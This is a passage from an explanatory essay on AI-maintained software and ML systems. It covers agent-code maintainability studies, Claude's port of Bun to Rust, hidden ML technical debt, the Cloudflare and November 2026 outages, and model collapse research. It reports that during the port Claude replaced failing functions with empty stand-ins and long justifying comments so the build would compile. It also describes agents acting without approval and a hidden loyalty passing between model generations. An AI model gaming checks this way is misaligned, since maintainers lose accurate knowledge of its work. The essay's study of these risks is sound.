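Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method called CodeThread and reached a less comforting result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they deleted the contents of the functions it would later affect and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the tests the original code had passed. The same agent then attempted the task once on the human code and once on the rewritten code.

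The agent did worse on agent-written code than on the other version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although both versions pass the same tests and the evidence from SWE-Maintain suggests it should do equally well on either. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the GLM 4.7 model on a set of longer tasks from professional software. In the other four combinations the agent did as well or better on agent-written code, including a gain of 6.2 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but that was on a set of only 16 tasks. Performance fell more on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) than on bug fixing.

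Patel and colleagues looked for the cause in the 454 cases where the two versions led to different outcomes. In 64.3% of them, the agent succeeded only on the human code. The odds of this were 1.83 times as high where an agent had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors. The length and complexity of the rewritten functions did not predict which version led to success.

Suppose a function in the metro software loads a passenger's photograph and stops with an error if the image is missing. An agent rewrites it to return an empty value instead. If every test supplies a valid image, both versions pass. Code added in a later repair that relies on the error will then keep running without a photograph.

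This explains only part of the gap. An AI judge classified the changes, and the researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand. The judge traced about 21% of individual failures directly to such a change, and the researchers could not isolate the causes of 74%.

The two studies reached different results on code that passes its tests, possibly because their designs differ. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites the functions that the next task will change, so that task works directly on any code with hidden differences. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones. The original changes were also small, with a median of 17 lines, which left less room for unnoticed differences. The studies also used different models, with CodeThread using GPT-5 and others of its generation.

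SWE-Maintain also contains an example of what CodeThread measures. An agent updated a scheduling library for a newer version of Python by fixing only the lines the task exercised, whereas the developers' fix defined the missing names once for the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Developers later added code that relied on the file-wide definitions, and the agent's version then failed eight of ten tests on an unrelated task.

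CodeThread can show the effect of who wrote a function even when test results don't differ, but it follows the code for only one further task. SWE-Maintain can show how failures carry over from task to task, but it stops after three tasks. SlopCodeBench follows a program through up to eight checkpoints but has no human-written version for comparison. A working system would accumulate thousands of changes, far more than any of them covers, so any claim about long-run decay is an extrapolation.

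*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a larger study that has no results yet. The study would have agents redo old fixes from established software projects, then compare how fast technical debt would have grown from release to release under agents and under people.

### The Bun port

The three studies tested models older or smaller than the strongest now in use, and none tested Claude Fable 5. The best evidence from that model is a single project, a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Anthropic owns Bun, so *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is a company's account of its own product.

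The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of the model at once, and the translation passed the full test suite on every platform after 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning.

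The project did not collapse, largely because of its tests. With more than 6,000 recorded changes, it would have collapsed if a quarter of Claude's changes had broken something and the damage had stayed in the code. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks. It is written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old program and the new one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, because the tests could act as a full specification of what the new program had to do. Failures therefore showed up quickly, and Claude could work through them, reducing the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner states that the team skipped or deleted none of the tests, and he checked that they were running.

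Sumner also intervened when the process itself went wrong. Early on, copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when told to get every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. The test suite would probably have exposed many of the empty functions eventually, but it could not have changed the instructions that led Claude to write them.

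The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, Claude translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looks almost the same. Rust leaves that kind of check out of release builds, along with any work done inside it. A feature depended on work done inside this check, so it failed for users but ran correctly in the developers' version. In another, a temporary value Claude left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

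The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one and is in wide use. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June. Willison found the number of a Bun version not yet officially released in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

The port is good evidence that AI can change a large program thousands of times in quick succession while keeping errors under control. But it was an unusually favourable case. A translation is not meant to change what a program does, so the old program and its tests already defined almost all of the correct behaviour. The agents in SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain had to meet new requirements that no earlier test covered. Sumner's team also has people review the fixes that Claude proposes for bugs found since the port. Police watchlist software changes whenever the rules do, and each time someone has to work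 out the new correct behaviour before any test can check for it.

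## Why a small change in a machine-learning system breaks distant parts

When one ordinary program depends on another, the dependency usually appears in the code, where a programmer or a tool can trace it. Machine-learning systems also depend on one another through the scores and data they exchange, and these dependencies may not appear in the code. A change that is correct in one program can therefore cause a failure several programs away.

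Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described how this happens in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They call the debt hidden because it lies in the connections between programs, so tidying the code of any one program does not remove it. They draw on experience with working systems and do not measure how often each problem occurs.

### A better matcher and a worse scheduler

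Suppose the metro's face matcher gives each sighting a similarity score from 0 to 100. A second program turns this into a risk score by adding 20 points if the sighting is near a government building. A third program, the patrol scheduler, sends a car whenever the risk score reaches 80. Engineers chose 80 because it worked well with the matcher they had.

Each day, cameras near government buildings record 1,000 people who resemble someone on the watchlist, and 50 of them are actually on it. The old matcher gives 40 of those 50 a similarity score of at least 60, and it gives 20 of the 950 lookalikes a score that high. The scheduler therefore sends a car to each of these 60 people, which uses every car the city has.

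Retraining then produces a better matcher, which also happens to give everyone higher scores. A network's scores have no fixed unit, so a 60 from one version may not mean the same as a 60 from the next. With a similarity cutoff of 75, the new matcher would flag 45 of the 50 wanted people and only ten lookalikes. But the scheduler's threshold of 80 still corresponds to a similarity of 60, and at that cutoff the new matcher flags 49 wanted people and 150 lookalikes.

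| Matcher and scheduler threshold | Requests for wanted people | Requests for lookalikes | Wanted people reached with 60 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old matcher, 80 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| New matcher, 80 | 49 | 150 | about 15 |
| New matcher, 95 | 45 | 10 | 45 |

The middle row assumes that the cars answer the 199 requests in no particular order. The new matcher is better at matching faces and nobody has changed the scheduler, yet the patrols now reach about 15 wanted people instead of 40. Raising the threshold to 95 would solve the problem, but someone first has to realise that the right threshold depends on the matcher. If monitoring software tracks only the number of requests, the jump could look like a rise in crime.

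### Links that the code does not show

Entanglement means that changing one input or part of a machine-learning system alters the behaviour of the others. Sculley and colleagues sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the risk score came from a trained model that weighed similarity, time of day and past arrests, and the old matcher was unreliable at night, the model would have learned to rely more on past arrests for night sightings. Retraining it on the new matcher's scores would shift that balance, so a person's risk score could change even though nothing about the person had. Changing a training setting or the choice of examples can have the same effect.

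One defence is to run several models separately and combine their answers, but this works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose a gate locks only if two face-matching models both report a match, and each wrongly matches 100 of every 1,000 lookalikes. If their mistakes are independent, both models wrongly match about ten of the same people. An update then cuts the second model's mistakes to 50, but the first model also gets all 50 of those faces wrong. The gate now wrongly locks for 50 people instead of ten, even though one model improved and the other did not change.

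Correction cascades arise when someone fixes a model's errors by adding another model on top. In the patrol example, the old matcher might score faces from blurry bus cameras 15 points too low. Retraining it would be slow, so an engineer or a repair program adds a small model that raises bus scores by 15, and later another that adjusts the result for night buses. When a new matcher handles blurry images well, the corrections are still in place. A lookalike who should score 50 now scores 65, and the system sends a patrol car.

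If an unattended system tests the new matcher alone, the system will install it and cause false alarms on the buses. If it tests the whole chain, it will reject the better matcher because the results get worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. The solution is to change the matcher and its corrections together, or to avoid the cascade by teaching the matcher to tell bus images from others.

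Other programs may also use a model's output without its maintainers knowing. Sculley and colleagues call these undeclared consumers. For example, the matcher might write its scores to a shared log, and the ruler's guards might have a garage door that reads the log and opens for any face scoring 85 or more against a guard's photograph. The new matcher gives 85 to strangers who used to get 70, so the door opens for them. People testing the matcher would miss this because they don't know the door uses its scores. Access controls on the log would prevent the problem, but someone has to set them up before the first undeclared program starts reading it.

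The chain also depends on data that other organisations control. Sculley and colleagues call such a source an unstable data dependency, because its owner can change it at any time, and even a correction can do harm. Suppose the metro's card system counts every journey twice, and a risk model learns to treat 20 recorded trips a week to the ministry district as a warning sign. When the card company fixes the count, the same travellers show ten trips and the model no longer flags them. The company has no reason to warn anyone, since as far as it knows it has only fixed a bug. Maintainers can protect the model by freezing a copy of the data until they have checked the new version, but the copy goes out of date and they have two versions to maintain.

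Inputs that hardly help a model are risky too. In an example from the paper, a company introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its database, and its model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. A clean-up program looking for obsolete code could easily delete the same code.

Configuration debt builds up in the settings that control a system, such as which inputs a model uses, which dates its training data covers and what thresholds it applies. The scheduler's threshold of 80 is one such setting, and nothing records that it suits only the old matcher. Settings can also switch old code back on. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

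AI maintainers might handle some of this better than people do. Sculley and colleagues recommend tools that record which programs use which data and check those records automatically. An AI agent could do the tedious work of keeping the records up to date, and could rerun the whole chain after every change. But the records would still omit any program that nobody had declared, and testing the whole chain would require knowing which patrols had stopped the right person.

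### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a "feature file" that lists the traits it should consider. Software regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network. The frequent updates help the model keep up with new kinds of bot.

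Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change was meant to improve security by letting users see details of tables they could already reach indirectly. The program that built the feature file queried for a list of columns without specifying which database to use. After the change, the query also returned a second set of columns, which filled the file with duplicates. The new file exceeded the bot-detection software's limit of 200 features, which was far above the 60 or so in use.

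A permissions change, frequent updates and a limit that saved memory and time were each sensible, but in combination they caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

The same file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The older version kept running and showed no error, but the model's output became useless. Every request got a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

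An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in customer traffic, but finding the cause took much longer. The database update was still in progress, so the program produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it reached, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, also went down by coincidence. Engineers suspected an attack and were not confident that the file was to blame until 13:37. They stopped the automatic updates, inserted an older file by hand and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

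Although no AI made the permissions change, automation spread the bad feature file worldwide within minutes, without a person approving each new file. Cloudflare has since promised to check the files its own systems generate as strictly as it checks files from users.

### The outages of November 2026

A year later, a run of failures hit services across the United States. Microsoft's email and other services failed around 12 November 2026, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. On 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase and several other banks had trouble with payments. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost some internal systems the same week.

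Cybersecurity experts believed the disruptions were likely linked to a rush of security patches, Reuters reported (Vicens and Anand, 2026). AI models had been finding security flaws much faster than before, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security firm Qualys. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches are often installed within hours, without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

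More changes can cause more failures even if each change is as good as before. If one change in 200 breaks something, an organisation that makes 60 changes a month has a failure about once every three months. At 1,200 changes, it has six a month. The number of possible interactions grows even faster, since 60 changes form 1,770 pairs and 1,200 form about 719,000, which is too many for anyone to test.

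Most of these patches also fixed flaws that no one was known to have exploited. Josh Bressers, of the security firm VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 and found known attacks using 1,363 of them. He argued that defenders should work out which flaws to fix first.

A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Fortune that an AI tool may find a flaw without identifying what the fix will break. The person who approves the patch, he said, "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to work on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

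People therefore approved many of these patches, so the episode does not test what AI would do unattended. If patches did cause the outages, the episode shows that a high volume of changes can overwhelm people who cannot see which parts depend on which.

Warner's statement was more cautious than his spokesperson's. He called his assessment preliminary and established no common cause, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC she was fairly confident that patching was the main cause, but acknowledged there was "no smoking-gun explanation".

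Some cases support the patching theory better than others. The FAA failure appears to have had nothing to do with AI. Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country* reports from congressional hearings that a technician was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a project to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable. The FAA had already installed 68 similar devices without trouble, but this time the cable was faulty, the backup line was copper, and an unneeded setting was on by default. The network flooded itself with about 1,000 connection attempts every five seconds. The technician had encountered the same configuration problem in October but went ahead anyway.

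Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also ruled out AI as the cause of his company's outage. In a CBS interview quoted in RadarOnline's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026), he blamed an interaction between software updated four months earlier, a new update and a shift in network traffic. Testing the new update alone could miss a delayed interaction like this, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

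The evidence on the banks is more mixed. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, called the outage "an isolated incident". One of Vicens and Anand's sources said the regulator planned a deeper investigation. According to eju.tv's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the fault was in an update to the bank's mainframe software, which JPMorgan had to withdraw. A bad update is therefore the probable cause, but this doesn't show that the update fixed a flaw found by AI.

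*Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported on 24 November that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for the recent bank glitches. The NSA said only that its service had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reported that officials from four financial regulators gave a House committee assurances about cyber defences, but included no finding on what had caused the outages.

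In ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*, researchers at the analyst firm Forrester describe the outages as "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems", the product of years of acquisitions, urgent demands and reasonable technical decisions. Their explanation is compatible with the patching theory, since a rush of patches would expose long-standing hidden dependencies.

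An outage could be harder to end when AI agents make the repairs themselves. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, predicted such an outage in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), three months before the November outages. He expects some companies to let agents respond first to faults and act without approval, and he expects this to work in many cases. But he thinks agents will eventually try to fix a fault they cannot handle and make it worse. Engineers would then have to work out both the original fault and what the agents had done, perhaps while the agents kept making changes, and a self-maintaining system would have no engineers to call in.

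## Model collapse from training on a model's own output

Retraining creates another hidden dependency, between a model and its earlier versions. A system with no annotators still needs training data, and the cheapest source is the output of the model already in service. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy or variety over successive generations of models trained on model-generated data. It can happen without the attacker that data poisoning requires or the new real data that causes catastrophic forgetting.

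### A bell curve that narrows

Suppose the metro tests its cameras on artificial crowds and needs a statistical model of passengers' heights. Real heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 cm. A program measures 100 passengers, fits a bell curve to their heights and discards the measurements. It then repeatedly draws 100 artificial heights from the latest curve and fits a new curve to them.

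To fit a curve, the program needs the mean and the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The simplest estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is too small. On average, it is (1 − 1/*n*) times the true variance for *n* measurements. With *n* = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original, giving a standard deviation of 6 cm.

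Rare cases disappear first. If the narrower curve is still centred on 170 cm, the share of passengers taller than 180 cm falls from 16% to 5%. The share taller than 200 cm falls from one in 740 to one in 2.8 million, so a camera that cuts off the heads of very tall people would pass its tests. The mean also shifts at random each round, and after 100 rounds an error of 8 cm would not be unusual. Larger samples slow these changes. With 10,000 measurements a round, the variance takes about 10,000 rounds to fall to 37% of its original value.

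Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance the same from round to round, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. After 100 rounds with *n* = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that with this corrected estimate and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

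*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run. A developer trains only one chain of models, so a good average over thousands of chains gives little assurance that this one won't collapse.

Categories can disappear completely. If one passenger in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a sample of 1,000 passengers has a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users, and a model fitted to a sample without them will never generate one.

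Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error:

- Sampling error arises because a finite sample misses some of what it comes from. It is what narrows the bell curve.
- A limited model cannot represent the data. If the passengers include many small children, the heights form two humps, and a single bell curve puts too many people in between.
- Imperfect training fails to find the best version that the model could represent, for example because the training procedure favours certain solutions.

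Errors can compound when a model is trained on its own output. A model that fits its sample too closely may generate cases that never occur, and the next model then learns them as real.

### The experiment behind the alarm

The term "model collapse" comes from a 2023 draft by Shumailov and colleagues, and the published version in *Nature* made the problem widely known. In the main experiment, the researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34.

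The model then took each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the original text and generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the real one. The researchers trained the next model on this dataset, used that model to generate another, and continued for several generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

Models trained on generated text did 20 to 28 perplexity points worse, though they still learned part of the task. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model listed languages and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. The researchers suspected repetition was the cause, so they penalised repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

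The experiment shows that the effect occurs in language models, but the conditions were harsh. The model was small and generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones. The main version also discarded the real data after the first round. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) analyses a simple statistical model of language and concludes that collapse always follows when training uses only artificial data. When real data is mixed in, the outcome depends on how much artificial data there is.

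### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, challenged the assumption that new data replaces old. They trained chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Error on held-out text rose in every configuration when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original ones and everything generated since.

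Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers ran a version in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

They explained these results with linear regression, which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others. Each round's artificial data contains new random noise, which shifts the next fit. Under replacement, these shifts add up, so after *n* rounds the expected squared error is *n* times that of the first model. Under accumulation, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total, relative to the first model's error, is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645). If the training set grows but contains only artificial data,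 each round adds 1/*i*, and that sum grows without limit.

| Training rounds | Error when artificial data replaces the old data | Error with a growing set of artificial data only | Error when real data stays and artificial data joins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) showed that the same limit holds for a large family of standard statistical models when the datasets are large. It holds even though the real data makes up only 1/*G* of the total after *G* rounds. The real data still constrains the result because every later batch comes from a model that learned partly from it.

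Accumulating data limits the damage but adds no information. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all the data after the first round is artificial, an estimate from the first batch alone does better than one that weights every batch equally. Its error stays at 1 instead of rising towards π²/6, or about 1.645. If the world never changed, a system without new real data would do better not to retrain. Systems need retraining because of drift, which the π²/6 bound assumes does not occur. For example, a model trained on old photographs cannot learn about cameras that the city installed last month.

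Accumulation was also less successful when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators called variational autoencoders on 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces. The error still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer appeared.

### Small shares and conflicting definitions

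In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied regression on a mixture in which artificial data makes up a fixed share. They found that even a 1% share can stop larger training sets from improving the model, which seems to contradict the bounded error.

This happens because a model fitted to a mixture of real and artificial data gives answers between the two. Suppose artificial records overstate passengers' heights by 5 cm and make up 10% of the data. The estimated average will be 0.5 cm too high, whether the program has a thousand records or a billion. In general, with plenty of data, the remaining squared error is the square of the artificial share multiplied by the average squared gap between artificial and real answers. A 10% share leaves 1% of that squared gap, and a 1% share leaves 0.01%. In the heights example, a 1% share would make the average half a millimetre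 too high. The 1% result is therefore true but easy to read too much into, because the error matters only to a system whose other errors are already smaller.

Giving artificial examples less weight does not remove the limit unless their influence is reduced almost to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also predict that larger models degrade more when artificial data differs substantially from real data, though this trend can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Their experiments with small language and image models confirmed the theory.

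Both results can be true because the two studies address different questions. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the gap between real and artificial answers fixed and ask whether more data removes the error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over successive rounds, in a setting where a larger first batch of real data also improves the artificial data.

*Position* (2025), a paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on the meaning of model collapse, argues that the same results can count as collapse for one researcher and not for another. Some researchers require error to grow without limit. Others count a model as collapsed if it has lost its rare cases or does worse than it would have with the same amount of real data. Schaeffer and colleagues want researchers to state which kinds of worsening they measured, and do not choose one definition themselves. In December 2025,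 *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* still reported that the field had no general definition of collapse.

The choice of definition matters for a watchlist system. The face generators that stopped producing glasses did not collapse if collapse means runaway error. But wanted people are rare among passengers, so a matcher could become much less useful to the police while its average accuracy hardly changed.

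### Other models and outside checkers

A government's systems may also train on one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each data source to the models that learn from it. A source is stable if it does not change, such as natural data or a frozen model. Under mild conditions, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model with no path leading to it from a stable source.

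Suppose a border agency's matcher trains only on its own output, so its errors grow with every round. A metro's matcher trains on both the border agency's data and fingerprint checks. It collapses too, because the fingerprint checks do not cancel the growing errors in the border data. If the border matcher also trained on some fingerprint checks, both could remain usable. An unattended system would need a record of where its data suppliers get their own data, but that record may not exist, as with the undeclared consumers of a model's scores.

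Another defence is to check artificial data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a checker, either a person or a better model, that accepts or rejects each example. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits degenerated badly without a checker, but with one they became sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

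The checker improves the model by adding information the model lacked, so the checker's errors limit the model's long-run accuracy. Suppose the true average height is 170 cm, a model trained on a small sample estimates 165, and the checker rejects heights too far from 172. Retraining first improves the model's estimate by raising it towards 170, but then raises it further to 172, where it stays. In the linear regression that Yi and colleagues analysed, a stricter checker changes how fast the model reaches its final estimate but not what that estimate is.

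A government could keep a checker that its engineers built before they left. The checker would guard against runaway errors, but it would also bias each new model towards conditions as they were when the engineers built it. If the system retrained the checker on its own accepted data, the checker would no longer be an outside source.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models may pass on traits that no checker could detect by reading the data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They then trained a "student" on this data, starting from the same base model as the teacher, and the student also came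 to prefer owls. Filtering the data for correct format did not prevent this.

The effect also appeared when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning, but not when teacher and student came from different base models. A self-maintaining system would normally build each version from the last or from the same base, and the transfer occurs under those conditions. Using a different base model for the student might block it, but the system would need a supply of such models.

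Subliminal learning is relevant to Forethought's scenario, in which each generation of AI passes a hidden loyalty to the next, because it suggests that some traits could pass on without explicit instruction in the training data. The same route could carry an unwanted trait that nobody has noticed, and a filter that looks for suspicious content would not stop it. But a liking for owls is much simpler than loyalty to a particular ruler, and the experiment covered only one round of teaching. Xie and Hu list as an open question whether traits persist over several rounds.

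### When a classifier labels its own data

The bell curve and the language models generate whole examples, whereas a face matcher usually only labels real images from the cameras. Tall passengers and people with glasses therefore do not vanish from its training images as they do from generated ones. The danger is that it labels those images wrongly.

A matching model that labels its own training data can pass its mistakes on to the next model, and a test labelled the same way counts those mistakes as correct. If the new model copies every label, its accuracy stays the same, but any later drift lowers it unnoticed.

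Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If a matcher occasionally mislabels a picture of a passenger because of a shadow, training on many other pictures of her can average out the error, and the new model can be better than the one that labelled its data. Yi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Feng and colleagues of simple classifiers with random errors in their labels, which found a sharp boundary between complete failure and perfect accuracy. But if the matcher always confuses a passenger with her sister, every picture has the same wrong label, so training on more of them won't correct the error.

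Amin and colleagues studied training in which each new example gets either its true label or one assigned by the previous model, and the training program cannot tell which. The standard method chooses the model that disagrees with the fewest labels. They showed that when more than half of the new labels come from the previous model, this method can stop improving, no matter how many rounds follow.

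A simple example shows why half is the dividing line. Suppose pairs of images that score above 70 show the same person, but the current model classifies a pair as a match only above 75, because its first training set had no pairs between 70 and 75. If the model supplies 60% of the new labels, then 60% of the pairs in that gap are labelled "different people" and 40% are labelled correctly. A program that minimises disagreements with the labels keeps the cutoff at 75. If the model supplied only 40%, most labels in the gap would be correct and the cutoff would move to 70.

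The same threshold applies when estimating an average from all the data so far. As long as artificial data makes up no more than half of each batch, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error. At 90%, halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds.

Amin and colleagues also construct training methods whose error shrinks towards zero whatever the share of model-made labels, provided some labels are right. They ignore how much computation the methods need, so their work shows that the problem has a solution but does not yet provide a tool that a ministry could install. A ministry that removes its officers and annotators lowers the share of independent labels, and if none remain, the guarantee does not apply.

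Engineers often try to improve self-made labels by keeping only those the model assigns with high confidence. This removes many wrong labels, but also the difficult cases. Suppose 98,000 of 100,000 images come from well-lit stations and 2,000 from dark ones, and the matcher is confident about 90% of the well-lit images and 30% of the dark ones. The new training set has 88,200 well-lit images and 600 dark ones, so the dark share falls from 2% to 0.7%. The next model trains on fewer dark images, so it may be confident about fewer of them, and the filter may discard still more. This selection can eventually remove rare cases entirely.

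Self-labelling can also make a system discard useful inputs. When thousands of measurements are available, engineers often rank them by how closely each one tracks the labels and keep only the highest-ranked. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied what happens when the labels come from the previous model. The ranking then favours the measurements that model already relied on. For example, if a metro risk model gave too little weight to the time of travel, its labels would hardly vary with time, so the next round of training could drop that input.

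Zhang and Chen tested this on a public dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. They generated labels over several rounds and tried three ways of ranking the measurements, repeating the test on 100 random splits of the data. With all three, the selected measurements moved away from those they would have selected using the real labels. Models that used these selections did worse even when trained on the real labels, because a model cannot use a measurement discarded in an earlier step. Repairing the damage requires rerunning the selection with real labels.

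Including some real labels in every round reduces the problem. Accumulating all earlier data can avoid it, but only if the pooled labels still rank the useful measurements above the useless ones. Once that order reverses, a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking more certain. The dataset was tiny compared with a city's, and the theory uses simplified linear models, so the results show how self-labelling can go wrong but not how fast a deployed matcher would decline. A metro's real labels would also be a skewed sample, because officers check the fingerprints only of people they stop, and the system helps decide whom they stop.

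## Policing data that confirms the model's own predictions

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. It has the same weakness as the metro's fingerprint checks, on a larger scale. The model sends patrols to a district, and the officers record the offences they find. Those records, which don't show what happened on streets where no officer was looking, become training data, and the retrained model sends more patrols to the same district.

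PredPol, the best-known product of this kind, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each square on the city map has a baseline rate of recorded crime, and every new record raises the expected rate there by an amount that fades with time. The method suits earthquakes better than crime because police patrols are not everywhere. Seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens, according to a remark quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

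### Two districts with the same crime rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a town has one patrol car and two districts, North and South, and a patrol is equally likely to find an offence in either. The police have three old records from North and two from South, so the urn starts with three red balls and two black ones. Each day the police draw a ball, send the car North for red or South for black, and put the ball back. If the patrol finds an offence, they add another ball of the same colour.

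The first new record has a 60% chance of coming from North, which would raise North's share of the balls to four in six, or 67%, and a 40% chance of coming from South, which would lower North's share to 50%. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 60%. New records therefore do not tend to move patrols back towards an equal split, and North's records tend to grow one and a half times as fast as South's, as though crime there really were higher.

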